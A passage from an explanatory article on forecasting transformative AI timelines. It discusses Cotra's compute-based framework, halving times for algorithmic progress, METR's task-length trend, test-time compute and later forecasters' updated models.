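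Alexander thinks her framework has held up in this respect. Researchers have been able to express improvements in the underlying technology as a multiple of compute. Capability on practical tasks has also risen. METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of software task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. If efficiency gains in language modelling had not carried over to useful work, this trend should have lagged far behind the growth in effective compute.

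That evidence comes mostly from software, where a program can check the work and developers train models heavily. One reader complained to Alexander that models improve at whatever companies train them to do and then fail at something unexpected. Three leading models had each invented lyrics when asked about those of a Greek song. Alexander replied that the easiest tasks on which models fail keep getting harder, and that he didn't think each fix simply created a new failure. Physical work is a clearer exception. Cotra had named motor control as one of the separate problems a transformative model might have to solve, and in Davidson's model physical tasks are still harder to automate than cognitive ones.

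So her reasons now justify a smaller adjustment than they did in 2020. Even her original factors would lengthen a halving time of 7.6 months to only 11 to 17 months. If four-fifths of the measured halvings carry over to the new task, its halving time is 9.5 months.

It is harder to decide which gains to count as algorithmic progress. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. A forecaster who compares only training compute with test scores will count some of this extra computation as algorithmic progress. Alexander considers the change a real break in the trend but thinks it is too small to matter on Cotra's scale of a dozen orders of magnitude. One critic of his post argued that it explains much of the recent acceleration and is the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times GPT-4's training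 compute, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another reader replied that long computation soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far developers can take it.

### What forecasters do now

Some forecasters have kept Cotra's structure and updated its inputs. In Crox's central scenario, the yearly gain from algorithms starts at threefold and falls to about 2.25-fold by the early 2030s, when the compute needed for a given result halves in just over ten months. In his conservative scenario, the gain is 1.5-fold a year throughout, a halving time of about 20 months, which is close to the fast end of Cotra's range. That scenario also has slower hardware growth and a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, but full automation still arrives in the mid-2030s because AI systems eventually speed up the research.

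*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places Cotra's report in a much older line of forecasts. Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. He predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s. Cotra instead counted the compute needed for training.

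Other forecasts start from the length of task that AI can complete. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team expects AI to begin seriously improving itself once it can handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. A forecaster can extend METR's trend to that point without a separate halving time, because the trend already combines the effects of compute and algorithms. But the forecaster then can't say what would happen if only one of them slowed down.

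Forecasters who want to allow for a slowdown in compute have to separate algorithmic progress from physical compute again. One way is to treat algorithmic progress as the output of research that uses compute for experiments. Alexander's growth figures imply about 0.86 halvings of the requirement for each doubling of physical compute. Suppose that this ratio holds and that compute for experiments grows in step with compute for training. If developers' compute then doubled only once a year, the halving time would lengthen from 7.6 months to 14. Under Cotra's assumptions, compute would double only 0.44 times a year once spending reached 1% of the largest economy's output, and the halving time would be about 32 months. Her original range of two to three years was too slow while AI companies were rapidly buying more chips, but it could be about right after the spending boom ends.
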